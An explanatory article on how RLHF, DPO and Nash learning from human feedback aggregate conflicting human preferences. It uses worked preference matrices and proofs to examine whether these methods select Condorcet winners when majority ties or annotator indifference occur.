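# Do alignment methods select the Condorcet winner when preferences are tied?

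## Pairwise preferences, Condorcet winners and ties

Companies that build large language models train them on human judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". People disagree about which answer is better, so the training method has to turn conflicting judgements into the behaviour of a single model. That makes it a kind of voting rule, and researchers have borrowed a standard for it from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. The standard is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers in each head-to-head comparison with another option. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about voting in 1785. By this standard, the trained model should give the Condorcet winner if one exists.

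Theorists have proved that some training methods select the Condorcet winner whenever one exists and that others do not. Most of the positive proofs assume that people never split exactly evenly between two responses. The question is whether methods that train on pairwise preferences still select an existing Condorcet winner when ties are possible, and what they select when a tie leaves no Condorcet winner.

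### From comparisons to a matrix

An annotator typically reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, but only some rating scales allow a tie. For an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave annotators six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no way to call the two equal. The scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes "about the same", and the one in *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model, includes "Tie".

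For a fixed prompt, the theory summarises people's preferences with one number for each pair of responses. The preference probability P(y ≻ y′) is the share of people who prefer response y to response y′, or equivalently the chance that a randomly chosen person does. P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1, and P(y ≻ y) is set to 1/2. The preference matrix is the grid of these numbers. The margin of y over y′ is the share preferring y minus the share preferring y′, which equals 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1, and y beats y′ when the margin is positive. In practice, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons and the learned model has to generalise to the rest. The definitions below set that problem aside by assuming that a method has the full matrix.

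### Two families of training

Both families act on a policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over possible responses to a given prompt.

Reward-based methods give every response a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model r under the Bradley-Terry assumption, P(y ≻ y′) = exp r(y) / (exp r(y) + exp r(y′)). This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of about 0.69 means that people favour y two to one. The developers then adjust the policy to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but skips the separate reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*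 (2025) derives DPO by using β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) as the score, where π is the policy in training, ρ is the reference policy and β is a constant. The developer then looks for the π that makes the recorded choices most likely. Given unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks responses by Borda score, their total of pairwise wins.

Game-theoretic training drops the score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed learning the preference matrix itself, with a neural network that takes two responses as input and estimates P(y ≻ y′). Write P(π ≻ π′) for the average of P(y ≻ y′) when y comes from policy π and y′ from policy π′. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) then looks for the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

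π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

This objective describes a game in which one player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π′), while the other picks π′ and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′), so one player's gain is the other's loss. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy here too. Without that penalty, the solution is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery.

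### A game with two responses

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, one per player, such that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. A policy that the first player may use at an equilibrium is a Nash solution, and it is what the fully trained model would follow. Take a small case from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), in which two of three voters prefer y₁ to y₂. The first player's payoffs are:

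| | Opponent gives y₁ | Opponent gives y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First player gives y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| First player gives y₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Let the first player give y₁ with probability p and the opponent give it with probability q. A player's strategy is pure if this probability is 0 or 1, and mixed otherwise. The first player's expected payoff is the sum of the four cells weighted by their probabilities, which is 1/2 + (p − q)/6. The first player always gains by raising p and the opponent always gains by raising q, so the only equilibrium is p = q = 1. The trained model therefore gives y₁ every time, even though a third of the voters prefer y₂.

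If the share is t instead of 2/3, the payoff becomes 1/2 + (t − 1/2)(p − q). The model gives y₁ every time when t is above 1/2, whether the majority is 51% or 99%, and y₂ every time when t is below 1/2. When t = 1/2, the second term is zero, so all four cells equal 1/2 and every pair of policies is an equilibrium. The objective then allows y₁ always, y₂ always or any mixture, and which one the model gives depends on something outside the game.

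### Winners, cycles and the Smith set

A Condorcet winner is a response y* with P(y* ≻ y) > 1/2 for every other response y. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other. In this matrix from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), each cell gives the share that prefers the row response to the column response. The winner is y₄, by slim margins.

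| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y₂ | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y₃ | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y₄ | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The other three responses form a Condorcet cycle, in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁. This cycle doesn't prevent the remaining response from being the Condorcet winner.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people choose a colour. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green, red, blue, and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. These majorities form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent, so there is no Condorcet winner. No set of scores can reproduce the majorities, because red would have to score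 above blue, blue above green, and green above red. In the NLHF game, a player who always gives red loses two times in three to a player who always gives green, and the equilibrium is to give each colour with probability 1/3.

Suppose there is also a fourth colour, yellow, which all three people rank last:

| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Blue | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
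| Green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses that each strictly beat every response outside it. Here it contains red, blue and green. *The River Method* (2025), a paper on voting rules, explains the set in terms of complaints. If someone objects that a majority prefers green to red, a defender of red can reply that red beats blue and blue beats green. No one can defend yellow this way. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only response in the Smith set. If no two responses are tied, the responses also sort into layers in exactly one way. Each layer is either a single response or a cycle, and it beats everything below it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu et al., 2025) builds on this structure.

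A weak Condorcet winner y* is a response that no other response beats in a pairwise comparison, meaning P(y* ≻ y) ≥ 1/2 for every y. Suppose that, of four annotators, two rank the responses y₁ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₂, one ranks them y₂ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₃, and one ranks them y₃ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₁.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| y₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| y₃ | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Nothing beats y₁, so it is a weak Condorcet winner, but because it only draws with y₂, there is no Condorcet winner. The draw also expands the Smith set to all three responses. Since y₁ does not strictly beat y₂, any set containing y₁ must also contain y₂, and since y₂ loses to y₃, it must contain y₃ too. A matrix can also have several weak winners. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) points out that when there are only two options and they draw, each is both a weak winner and a weak loser.

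Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, state the two corresponding requirements on a method. Condorcet consistency requires the method to select only the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Weak Condorcet consistency requires the method to permit every weak Condorcet winner as an outcome. A method that permits either response in a two-way tie therefore meets the second requirement, regardless of which response the trained model gives.

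### Indifference and majority ties

In this literature, "tie" can mean either indifference, where one annotator judges two responses equally good, or a majority tie, where a group's margin between two responses is zero. The no-tie assumption in Liu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues is that P(y ≻ y′) ≠ 1/2 for any two distinct responses, which excludes majority ties. Liu and colleagues exclude indifference separately, by assuming that every annotator has a strict ranking.

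A majority tie can occur even when no annotator is indifferent. In the last example, all four annotators had strict rankings, but they split two against two over y₁ and y₂.

Indifference also doesn't have to produce a majority tie. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, count separately the people who strictly prefer x, those who strictly prefer y, those who are indifferent and those who express no preference. They calculate P(x ≻ y) by adding half of the indifferent people to those who prefer x, then dividing by the total in the first three groups. If six people out of ten prefer x, two prefer y and two are indifferent, then P(x ≻ y) = (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7, so x wins the majority comparison. The half credit ensures that P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ x) = 1. It also means that an odd number of annotators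 can produce a majority tie. If one prefers x, one prefers y and one is indifferent, then P(x ≻ y) = (1 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2.

Tie labels in real data can match neither definition. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* could not rate two responses as equal, yet some pairs in the dataset have the overall label "A = B". Wang and colleagues keep the three annotations that agree most, discard the pair if those three lie more than two points apart, and round the average to the nearest whole number. The result is zero, or "A = B", only when three "slightly better" votes split two to one and average a third of a point. So nobody was indifferent, and two of the three annotators favoured the same response. Wang and colleagues exclude these pairs when they train reward models.

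### Differing definitions of a winner

Liu et al. and Shi et al. require a Condorcet winner to beat every other alternative by a strict majority. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) require only that at least half of the voters prefer it to any other alternative, which is the definition of a weak Condorcet winner. If voters split evenly between two responses, both are winners under Cai and Zheng's definition and neither is under the strict one. The choice of definition can determine whether a theorem is true. For example, the claim that NLHF gives only the Condorcet winner holds in the two-response game for a strict winner but fails for a weak one, because every policy is a solution when voters are evenly split.

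*Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (Boehmer and Dierking, 2026) studies elections in which voters choose among ways of pairing up people or things. When voters only approve or disapprove of each option, a weak Condorcet winner always exists, but deciding whether a strict one exists is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method.

Definitions of majority preference can also differ when some voters are indifferent. Boehmer and Dierking ignore indifferent voters and compare how many people strictly prefer each option. Maura-Rivero and colleagues define a Condorcet winner by the same count. Suppose 40% prefer *a*, 30% prefer *b* and 30% are indifferent. Then *a* wins by this count, but not if winning requires more than half of all voters to prefer it. If each indifferent voter counts as half a vote for each option, *a* scores 0.55 and passes the more-than-half test too.

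Maura-Rivero and colleagues also define majority consistency, which requires a rule to select any response that at least half of the people rank first. If exactly half rank red first and the other half rank blue first, the rule must select both, so no rule that returns a single response can satisfy the definition. This case is also a counterexample to their remark that a majority winner is clearly a Condorcet winner, since neither red nor blue beats the other. Changing "at least half" to "more than half" fixes both problems.

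## Reward-based training and the Borda rule

Bradley-Terry training can rank the Condorcet winner second even when no two responses are tied. The best-fitting scores match each response's total wins rather than the result of each comparison.

### From the likelihood to the Borda score

Write σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that a share σ(r(a) − r(b)) of people prefer response a to response b. Suppose that the developer compares every pair equally often, has unlimited data and can give each response any score at all. Training minimises a loss, the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices. For one pair it averages

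−P(a ≻ b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(b ≻ a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

The derivative with respect to r(a) is σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a ≻ b), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best fit these differences sum to zero over all of a's rivals:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a ≻ b), summing over every b other than a

The right-hand side of this first-order condition is a's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The fit must match that total, but its prediction for every individual comparison can be wrong.

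Adding 1/2 to both sides of the first-order condition, for a's comparison with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all responses b, including a. Since f is the same for every response and always increases with t, the response with the larger Borda score must have the larger reward. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the first-order condition back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

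Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They count an annotator's indifference as half a win for each response, so their theorem needs no assumption about ties. They also add a small penalty on large scores, because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. For instance, if a response wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit.

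The other assumptions matter more. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia showed in 2020 that Bradley-Terry fitting can contradict a clear majority ranking when some pairs get more comparisons than others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that this can happen even with equal numbers of comparisons if the developer restricts the reward to a linear function of fixed features.

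### Five annotators and three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the problem with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats red by three to two and beats green by three to two, so blue is the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores come out differently:

| | Wins over red | Wins over blue | Wins over green | Borda score |
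|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red finishes ahead because all five people prefer it to green, while two people put blue last. A reward model fitted to these preferences therefore scores red highest. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model this way, it answered red almost every time.

The best-fitting scores put red 0.31 above blue and blue 1.24 above green. These are the shares they predict, next to the real ones:

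| | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer red to green | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Prefer red to blue | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Prefer blue to green | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Red's two shares add up to 1.40 in both columns, as the first-order condition requires. But the model predicts the wrong majority between red and blue, because it can't match red's unanimous win over green without also raising red's share against blue.

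Although nobody ranks green first, including it can change whether red or blue gets the higher reward. Without green, blue beats red by three to two, and the reward model ranks blue first. The result also depends on how often green appears in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score, for any sampling distribution, as the chance that a person prefers it to a rival drawn from that distribution. If green makes up a share g of the draws, red's score exceeds blue's by 0.5g − 0.1. Red therefore ranks first when green makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and blue when it makes up less. Developers usually draw these responses from the model itself, so the responses it tended to produce before preference training can determine which colour has the higher reward.

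### The defence: one label per comparison

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice when the Borda result implies that it fails almost every majority standard in social choice theory. They argue that the failures depend on split votes, and that typical training data contains none.

The condition applies to the set of responses to one prompt. Exactly one labeller compares each pair of distinct responses and states a strict preference, so every recorded P(y ≻ y′) is either 0 or 1. Different labellers may handle different pairs. The labels may form cycles, even when they all come from the same person.

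Under this condition, Xiao and colleagues prove that reward modelling is Condorcet consistent. They also prove pairwise majority consistency, meaning that if the majority results form a complete ranking, the rewards give the same ranking. When every comparison is all or nothing, a response's Borda score is the number of rivals it beats. Among n responses, a Condorcet winner beats n − 1 and every other response beats at most n − 2. So the Borda rule, which can miss the Condorcet winner in general, always picks it on this kind of data.

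The proof has an easily filled gap. It relies on the first-order condition, which holds only if a best fit exists. Here a Condorcet winner wins all its recorded comparisons, so its ideal score is infinite and there is no best fit. Adding the penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues use fills the gap, because the penalised loss always has a minimum and its scores still follow the Borda order.

The evidence that the condition holds in practice is a labelling procedure and an argument about cost. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons. Having a second person label each comparison would roughly double the cost of labelling. Xiao and colleagues don't count how many datasets fit the condition, and some don't fit it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has several annotations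 per pair. But Halpern and colleagues report that developers often reduce such annotations to one majority label before training. This also produces zeros and ones, so the defence covers more data than its literal condition suggests.

The theorem's main weakness is that when only one person labels each pair, that person's choice counts as the majority. The theorem guarantees that RLHF finds the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, which may not be the Condorcet winner among the people the labellers represent. Suppose each pair of colours goes to one of the five colour-choosers from the earlier example, drawn at random and independently each time. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the others with probability 0.6. The recorded winner is then red 40% of the time and blue 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24%. So even on data that meets the condition exactly,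 RLHF is slightly more likely to pick red than blue, the colour most people prefer. If one randomly chosen person labels all three pairs, the recorded winner is that person's favourite, which is blue 60% of the time.

The condition has to hold for the reward model as well as for the dataset. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand nearly identical prompts, each with one label per pair from a different person. A reward model that gives the same scores on all thousand prompts is in effect fitting the average of a thousand opinions, so it produces the ordinary Borda ranking again. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's consistency "largely incidental", a side effect of tight labelling budgets. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites their theorem only for data with a single evaluator per comparison.

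### Counting majorities instead of votes

For data with several labellers per comparison, Xiao and colleagues propose a small change to the loss. For each pair, the developer checks which response most labellers prefer and enters one comparison, won by that response:

minimise −Σ 1[P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) > 1/2] · log σ(r(yᵢ) − r(yⱼ))

The bracketed term equals 1 if a majority prefers yᵢ and 0 otherwise. Rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by majority. In the five-person example, blue beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so blue comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that this version is Condorcet consistent when every labeller ranks all the responses. The drawback is that the developer must collect data from enough labellers per pair to establish a majority.

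Both theorems exclude ties. Under the one-labeller condition, a single strict label rules out both indifference and majority ties. The proof for the modified loss assumes either an odd number of labellers or an arbitrarily chosen winner in each tied pair.

This exclusion is harmless when there is a strict Condorcet winner. That response never ties with another, so ties can occur only between its rivals. However the developer settles those ties, the winner has n − 1 wins and every rival has at most n − 2. Ties are a problem for the Copeland version only when no strict Condorcet winner exists.

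### How far DPO follows Borda

DPO fits the same likelihood, and Holliday and colleagues write its solution as a voting rule:

π(x) ∝ ρ(x) · u(x)^(1/β)

Here u(x) = e^(r(x)) is the response's Bradley-Terry strength and, as before, ρ is the reference policy and β is DPO's constant. They prove that π ranks responses by Borda score if every annotator strictly ranks all the responses and the reference policy is uniform, giving each response the same probability.

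A uniform reference matters because π multiplies the strength by ρ(x). Under any reference policy, the ratio π(x)/ρ(x) follows Borda order, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also shows. Borda therefore determines which responses gain most relative to their starting probability, but a response that gains less can still end up as the most common answer. In the five-person example with β = 0.1, a common default, training multiplies the odds of red against blue by about 21. If the reference policy favours blue by more than that, the trained model still produces blue more often than red. Such lopsided starting points are normal. For one prompt in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of human rankings, Holliday and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-7B put about 96% of its probability on one of four candidate responses and less than 0.001% on each of two others.

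Strict, complete rankings matter because they guarantee that every pair gets the same number of comparisons. Suppose ten annotators compare y with z and six prefer y, while three compare x with z and two prefer x. Nobody compares x with y. The best fit makes x twice as strong as z and y 1.5 times as strong as z, so x ranks first even though it has two wins and y has six. Indifference can have a similar effect because the DPO objective that Holliday and colleagues analyse counts only strict preferences, so pairs that leave many people indifferent carry less weight.

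Their theorem also requires that no group of responses wins every comparison against the rest. Otherwise the strengths grow without bound, as they do for the Condorcet winner in Xiao and colleagues' data. This is a mild restriction when many people rank the same few responses, and 1,320 of CoVal's 1,399 sets of rankings satisfy it. When Holliday and colleagues trained Qwen and Mistral models with DPO on CoVal rankings, the resulting probabilities closely matched the formula, including in cases where DPO breaks voting axioms that a Borda-based lottery satisfies.

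### What happens to a tie

If we remove one of the three people who rank blue first, two of the remaining four rank red over green over blue, and the other two rank blue over red over green.

| | Wins over red | Wins over blue | Wins over green | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Blue | 2 | – | 2 | 4 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red and blue tie head to head. Red beats green, and blue ties with green. Nothing beats either red or blue, so both are weak Condorcet winners, but there is no strict Condorcet winner. Red still outscores blue six to four under the Borda rule, entirely because red does better against green.

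Reward-based training thus breaks a majority tie by how well the tied options do against third options. The best-fitting scores predict that 68% of people prefer red to blue, when the real figure is 50%. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO then gives red about 1,900 times as often as blue. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related method that fits preference shares by least squares, favours red less strongly. Holliday and colleagues show that IPO weights each response by an exponential of its Borda score. With its regularisation strength at 0.1, it gives red about five times as often as blue. Making green rarer in the comparisons reversed the order in the five-person example, but here red stays ahead as long as green appears at all.

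Reward-based methods also have ties, but at a different split of preferences. If a share s of people rank blue, red, green and everyone else ranks red, green, blue, then red's average Borda score is 2 − s and blue's is 2s.

| Share s | Majority between red and blue | Red's score | Blue's score | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Tie | 1.50 | 1.00 | Red |
| 3/5 | Blue | 1.40 | 1.20 | Red |
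| 2/3 | Blue | 1.33 | 1.33 | Equal |
| 3/4 | Blue | 1.25 | 1.50 | Blue |

Blue becomes the Condorcet winner as soon as s passes 1/2, but it doesn't get the higher reward until s passes 2/3. At exactly 2/3, people favour blue two to one but the rewards are equal, so the trained model keeps the reference policy's odds between red and blue.

The Copeland version treats the four-person tie differently. Read literally, its loss drops every tied pair, so it keeps only red's win over green and has no term for blue. If the developer instead flips a coin for each tied pair, red ranks first with probability 1/2 and blue with probability 1/4. In the remaining quarter of cases, the results form a cycle in which blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, and all three colours get the same reward.

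## The guarantee for game-theoretic training when ties are excluded

In the five-person colour example, reward-based training picks red, but NLHF picks blue, the Condorcet winner. In a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu and colleagues prove that NLHF always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists. They assume that no two responses are tied and regard the assumption as harmless. This result holds without the assumption, but they need it for their other main claim, that a model trained by NLHF varies its answers whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

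### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 in their paper covers pure equilibria, in which each player gives one fixed response. If no two responses are tied, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and the only equilibrium is then for both players to give that winner. This implies that NLHF is Condorcet consistent (Proposition 3.6). Both results apply to the game without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, or to the limit as that penalty shrinks to zero.

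The proof uses the fact that a policy is a Nash solution exactly when it scores at least 1/2 against every response. Any policy scores exactly 1/2 against itself, because P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1. At an equilibrium, the first player must therefore score at least 1/2, since they could get that much by copying the opponent. The opponent can also copy the first player, so the score is exactly 1/2, and the opponent can't lower it by changing policy. Conversely, if π scores at least 1/2 against every policy, then every policy scores at most 1/2 against π, so neither player gains by changing policy when both use π.

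Now suppose that y* is a Condorcet winner. It scores 1/2 against itself and more against every other response, so always giving y* is a Nash solution. To see that there is no other, take a policy π that gives other responses with total probability w > 0. Its score against y* is

P(π ≻ y*) = (1 − w)/2 + Σ π(y) P(y ≻ y*), summing over every y other than y*

Each P(y ≻ y*) is below 1/2, so the whole score is below 1/2 and π is not a solution.

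For the converse, suppose that always giving y* is a Nash solution. Then P(y* ≻ y) ≥ 1/2 for every y. If there are no ties, this inequality is strict for every y other than y*, so y* beats every other response and is the Condorcet winner.

### A winner above a cycle

A cycle forces the model to mix its answers in the three-colour example, but not in every case. Liu and colleagues show this with the earlier four-response matrix, in which y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle and y₄ beats all three. The table gives the lowest payoff each response can get.

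| First player always gives | Opponent's best reply | First player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | y₃ | 0.46 |
| y₂ | y₄ | 0.48 |
| y₃ | y₂ or y₄ | 0.49 |
| y₄ | y₄ | 0.50 |

Only y₄ reaches 1/2, so it is the only pure solution, and by the theorem there are no mixed ones. Without y₄, the equilibrium would be to give y₂ two thirds of the time and y₁ and y₃ a sixth each. That mixture scores 1/2 against each response in the cycle, but only 0.48 against y₄.

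The slim margins don't change the result. A model that gives y₄ 90% of the time and y₃ 10% scores 0.499 against y₄, which is enough to rule it out. Reward-based training also ranks y₄ first here, because y₄'s shares against the other three total 1.56 and the next highest total is 1.52.

### Where the assumption matters

The proof uses the no-tie assumption only once, at the end of the converse, to turn "at least 1/2" into "more than 1/2". The argument that a Condorcet winner y* is the only solution relies only on comparisons between y* and each other response, so ties among the other responses don't affect it. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer y* to y₁, 60% prefer y* to y₂, and y₁ and y₂ tie. A policy that outputs y₁ or y₂ with total probability w scores 1/2 − 0.1w against y*, however it divides w between them.

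Proposition 3.6 is therefore true with or without ties. Halpern and colleagues state the same result for maximal lotteries without assuming that there are no ties. If there is a strict Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability.

The converse fails when ties are possible. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) had already proved a version that covers ties in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*. They call a symmetric zero-sum game "generalized rock-paper-scissors" if every option loses to some other option, and they show that a symmetric zero-sum game with finitely many options has a pure equilibrium if and only if it is not of this kind. In the terms used here, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when there is a weak Condorcet winner.

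Liu and colleagues cite a later version of this work and present their theorem as stronger because it adds uniqueness. But uniqueness fails whenever the weak winner isn't a strict one. Suppose nothing beats y*, but it ties with at least one other response. Let q be a Nash solution of the game restricted to the responses that tie with y*. A policy that usually gives y* but follows q with some small probability scores 1/2 against y* and at least 1/2 against each of the tied responses. If that probability is small enough, the policy also scores more than 1/2 against everything that y* beats, so it is a second Nash solution.

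A version of the theorem holds without any assumption about ties: a policy that always gives y* is the only Nash solution exactly when y* is a strict Condorcet winner.

In the four-annotator example from the first section, the tie allows many solutions. There, y₁ draws with y₂ and beats y₃ by three to one, while y₃ beats y₂ by three to one. A policy must never give y₃ to score 1/2 against y₁, and must then give y₁ at least half the time to score at least 1/2 against y₃. Every policy that meets both conditions is a solution, so the trained model may give y₂ as often as half the time, even though three of the four annotators prefer y₃ to y₂. The presence of y₃ still affects the outcome, because without it the model could give y₂ every time.

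### What the assumption protects

Liu and colleagues recommend NLHF partly because it can keep minority opinions in a model's output, since its solutions are mixed exactly when no Condorcet winner exists. This claim depends on the no-tie assumption. When a population splits evenly between two responses, NLHF can still collapse to a single answer, which Liu and colleagues want to avoid. They also note that a mixed solution uses at least three responses when there are no ties, but in the four-annotator example a mixed solution uses only two.

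Another of their results, that every Nash solution gives only responses in the Smith set, holds even with ties, although their proof again assumes there are none. Suppose a policy π gives responses outside the set with probability v > 0. If π also gives some responses inside the set, let π̃ be the policy that gives only those, in the same proportions. Against π, π̃ faces a response inside the set with probability 1 − v and scores 1/2 on average. With probability v it faces one outside the set and scores more than 1/2. Its overall score is above 1/2, so π scores below 1/2 against π̃ and is not a Nash solution. If π gives no responses inside the set, any response in the set beats it, so π is again not a solution.

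The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because a tie can enlarge the Smith set, as it does in the four-annotator example. NLHF also doesn't have to use every response in the set. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a cycle, and the only solution gives three of them with probability 1/3 each and never gives the fourth, which scores 4/9 against that mixture.

RLHF and NLHF also agree when there are ties, as long as preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties or a penalty for departing from the reference policy, both methods give the response with the highest score. If several responses tie for the top score, both methods allow any mixture of them.

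### Two defences of the assumption

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for excluding ties. An odd number of annotators can't split evenly, and "a more precise comparison" can resolve any tie that occurs. Shi and colleagues repeat both reasons and call the assumption "minimal and practically reasonable".

An odd number of annotators rules out a tie only if every annotator judges the pair and states a strict preference. That is true in Liu and colleagues' model but may not be in real annotation. Three annotators can tie if one of them states no preference, and five can tie if only four label the pair.

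Using an odd number of annotators also cannot remove a tie in the population they represent. A panel of 101 annotators with strict preferences must produce a majority for one of two responses, even if the model's users are split exactly in half between them.

The defence based on precision works well when annotators are indifferent, since an annotator who looks more closely may find a slight preference. It doesn't help when four annotators have firm preferences and split two to two. More annotators can reveal which response a population prefers, but detecting a narrow majority takes many of them. In the four-response matrix, 51% of people prefer y₄ to y₃. A random sample of 101 people has about a 58% chance of finding that majority, and raising the chance to 97.5% takes about 9,600 people.

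If the population is evenly split, a larger sample doesn't help. Any odd-sized sample favours each response with probability 1/2. The favoured response's average lead shrinks from about 8 percentage points with 101 people to about 0.8 points with 10,001, but in a two-response game NLHF always gives that response, however small its lead. Two companies that sample the same user population with equal care could therefore train models that always give opposite answers.

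Liu and colleagues add that resolving a tie doesn't affect their theoretical analysis. It can, however, change the trained model a great deal. Suppose a finer survey moves the tied pair in the four-annotator example slightly away from an even split and leaves the other two pairs at three to one:

| Share preferring y₁ to y₂ | Model gives y₁ | Model gives y₂ | Model gives y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
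| 50% | 50% to 100% | 0% to 50% | 0% |
| 49% | 49% | 49% | 2% |

At 51%, y₁ is the Condorcet winner, while at 49% the three responses form a cycle. A shift of two percentage points in one comparison therefore raises the probability of y₂ from zero to almost one half. These two results are close to opposite ends of the range that NLHF permits at the tie.

### An experiment without ties

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model that had not been instruction-tuned. The prompt asked for the model's favourite colour from a short list. They built each dataset from 2,048 synthetic comparisons. For each one, they drew two colours at random, drew a person from an invented population, and recorded which colour that person preferred.

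They trained one copy of Gemma by RLHF, using a learned reward model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained another by self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which seeks the equilibrium of the preference game. SPO samples several answers from the model, scores each by its average preference share against the others, and then updates the model toward the answers that scored well. Here are the populations and the results:

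| Population | Majorities | RLHF with PPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colours | Blue beats red 3–2 and green 3–2; red beats green 5–0 | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people, without green | Blue beats red 3–2 | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people, three colours in a cycle | Each colour wins one comparison 2–1 | Green every time | Each colour about a third of the time |

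All three SPO results agree with the theory. In the first two rows, adding green, an irrelevant alternative, switches the RLHF model from blue to red. The SPO model gives blue in both cases, as the theorem predicts, because blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green. In the cyclic case the three colours have equal Borda scores, so the reward model has no basis for ranking one above another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the RLHF model's choice of green as arbitrary.

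The experiment's conditions were close to those of the theorem. Neither method penalised departures from the original model. SPO took its preference shares directly from the dataset, whereas a practical system would have to learn them with a neural network. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also sampled a tenth of each SPO batch uniformly from the three colours, which kept all three in the training data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the optimiser can find the equilibrium of a small game, but it doesn't test whether a learned preference model gets the majorities right.

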